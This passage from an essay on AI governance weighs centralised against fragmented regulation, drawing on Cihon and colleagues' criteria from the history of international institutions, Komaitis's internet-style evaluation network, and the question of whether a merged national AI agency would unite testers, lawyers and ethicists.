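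The experiments are useful only if someone compares the results. California and New York, for example, have chosen different deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents. If someone collects comparable records from both states, officials could learn in a few years whether the shorter deadline produces earlier warnings or just less informative reports. Cihon and colleagues note that some supporters of polycentric governance trust an "invisible hand" to sort out which institution should do what.

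The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that 2025 ended the hope of a common international framework, and that governance will increasingly take shape where people use AI, such as in banks, hospitals, drug laboratories and city governments. This looks sound as a forecast about countries, but it doesn't show that fragmentation protects people, since fragmentation could last and still do harm. Local knowledge does matter within a country, because a health regulator will probably know more than a general AI regulator about how doctors use a diagnostic program.

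The law firm Brabners raises the same concern about the British plan. In *AI & Human Rights*, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) warn that one regulator for every sector might lack specialist knowledge and impose the same rules on hospitals and law firms. They think the new body would have to work closely with the existing regulators, in which case Britain would still have a coordination problem.

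Komaitis (2026) makes a more constructive case for several centres in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*. No single organisation runs the internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force develops technical standards, regional registries manage the numbers that identify connected devices, and ICANN coordinates domain names and other identifiers. Each has a narrow job, and common standards connect their work.

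Komaitis finds the closest parallel in internet security. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, disrupted much of the internet, and the first response was uncoordinated. One new centre opened for such incidents, but it didn't become a world authority. Companies, universities and countries set up their own response teams, and in 1990 some of them formed FIRST, a forum for exchanging information. Komaitis wants AI evaluation to develop similarly. A researcher in Nairobi might notice a fault in a local language that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss, and common methods would let both use the finding.

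Such a network would need shared standards for evaluation and reporting, secure ways to exchange sensitive findings, accreditation for evaluators, and controlled access to models. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the early internet, with a few companies controlling most of the computing power and expertise.

Another weakness of the comparison is that network operators had a reason to follow the internet's standards voluntarily, since anyone who ignored them would have trouble exchanging data with others. An AI developer who refuses an evaluation can still sell the model. The incentive to cooperate would have to come from elsewhere, probably from a law requiring developers to give evaluators access to their models.

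FIRST also connects people who do much the same work. An incident responder in Norway can understand a report from one in Japan because both are security engineers. Komaitis wants the network to include governments, researchers and civil society groups, each contributing something different, but the history of incident response doesn't show how to get an engineer's finding to a lawyer who needs it.

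### Six criteria from the history of international bodies

Cihon and colleagues looked at earlier international institutions, mainly in trade, climate and arms control, for lessons about AI. They define centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is near the centralised end of this range, and environmental agreements are near the other. By "fragmentation" they mean a patchwork of international organisations that differ in scope, membership and often rules. Several of the paper's criteria also help in judging a national AI regulator, although it doesn't address the division among engineers, lawyers and ethicists.

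| Criterion | Favours | Main historical case | Relevance to a national AI regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political power | A central body | Fear of breaking WTO rules led environmental treaties to avoid trade measures | High: other agencies may defer to it |
| Efficiency and participation | A central body | Hundreds of environmental agreements strain governments with small staffs | High: small companies and campaign groups face the same burden |
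| Slowness and brittleness | Several bodies | The Kyoto climate treaty took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force | High: a new agency needs legislation and may suit yesterday's AI |
| Breadth against depth | Several bodies | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join | Low: a company can't decline to join a national law |
| Forum shopping | Depends on design | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property until they reached the WTO | Moderate: companies can relabel products |
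| Policy coordination | Depends on design | Separate trade agreements merged into the WTO, but only after decades | High: agencies can give conflicting orders |

The best example of harm from fragmentation involves hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial chemicals. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged their use as a substitute for chemicals that damaged it. But hydrofluorocarbons are powerful greenhouse gases, so the treaty was promoting what climate negotiators wanted to reduce. Governments agreed to correct this almost thirty years later. Each group of experts had solved its own problem, much as the insurer's lawyers did when they advised deleting the data on gender.

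The WTO example is more ambiguous than the table suggests. Cihon and colleagues rightly count the organisation's effect on environmental treaties as a sign of its power, but an environmental negotiator might describe the same effect as one domain suppressing another. If engineers ran a powerful AI regulator, ethics boards might learn, without being ordered to, to raise only the objections that engineers could test.

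Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks to illustrate how slow central institutions can be. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 percent. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38 percent cut. Both rounds took place under the same trade agreement, so the comparison shows that large negotiations are slow, but not quite that central institutions are. The later round also covered many more subjects.

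Lobbying could be a problem under either arrangement. With a single regulator, companies have only one body to influence, and Cihon and colleagues mention accusations of undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. With many bodies, however, the richest companies and countries can afford to send people to every meeting, while campaign groups can't. Participation in international AI governance is already unequal. *Architecture Without an Architect?* cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven countries were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred were party to none.

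Forum shopping can be useful. When talks on landmines stalled in one forum, campaigners and sympathetic governments moved to another and produced a treaty banning the mines. Similarly, if one regulator turned patients away, they might take their complaint to a second, which they couldn't do if there were only one.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body with a manageable set of issues could be better than the present arrangement, but a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". It might survive for decades without doing much, and governments would hesitate to build a rival. A public failure could also discredit better proposals. To guard against these risks, Cihon and colleagues suggest expiry dates, regular renegotiation, or a structure that can grow in stages.

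The warning is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The main example of an institution that is slow to change is the International Labour Organization, which struggled to reform in the 1990s. Cihon and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate each criterion and didn't systematically compare central and scattered institutions. They also concede that structure may not be the real problem. The WTO had American support, which may explain its strength. *Architecture Without an Architect?* makes a similar objection to Maas's later book, which often discusses what "we" should do about AI without explaining why the states and companies that hold power would do it.

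They advised waiting and tracking whether the rules of different bodies conflict, whether the bodies act to support each other, and whether they organise themselves to fill gaps. Researchers could survey officials, map the links between institutions, and use software to find contradictions in their documents. A government could ask the same questions about its own regulators. Britain's experience partly answers whether regulators organise themselves to fill gaps. Its voluntary regulators' forum had existed for six years when the parliamentary committee found so many gaps, and the forum was unlikely to close them because it can't change its members' remits.

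### Whether a merged agency would join the domains

If a government went further than the British committee and put its model testers, its lawyers and a panel of ethicists into one AI agency, some barriers between them would disappear immediately. Laws that stop one regulator from disclosing a company's information to another would no longer keep them from sharing it, and the head of the agency could settle disputes such as how to balance strict age checks against privacy.

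Putting specialists in one organisation doesn't guarantee that they will share what they know. The board that knew too little about the Boeing 737 MAX's flight control software was part of the agency that certified the aircraft. CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on its own department's export controls. One of the lawyers who raised concerns about Robodebt worked in the department running it.

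A merger also makes disagreements less visible. When two regulators take different positions, companies, journalists and courts can see it. A merged agency normally announces one decision, and outsiders may never learn that the testers objected. Ethicists, who have the fewest legal powers and rely most on objecting in public, lose the most. Publishing dissents, as many courts do, would limit this loss.

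An agency might not have an ethical remit. Regulators enforce laws, so they can usually act on an ethical concern only after a legislature has made it a legal duty. The British committee addresses ethical concerns through human rights law, which covers many of them, including discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. It probably wouldn't cover a companion chatbot that gradually makes adults lonelier, with their consent and without breaking any rule.

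Staff who understand more than one field would help in either a merged agency or separate regulators. The committee's adviser, Karen Yeung, is a professor of law, ethics and informatics, and Parliament could get her advice without reorganising any regulator. Such people are rare, though, so a merged agency would still need a procedure for staff who know only one field. It could use the same kind of shared file as a company's joint review, and forbid a decision until its testers, lawyers and ethicists had each signed the file or written down why they refused. Separate regulators could keep the same file under a written agreement, but a merged agency has the advantage that its head could discipline anyone who ignored it.
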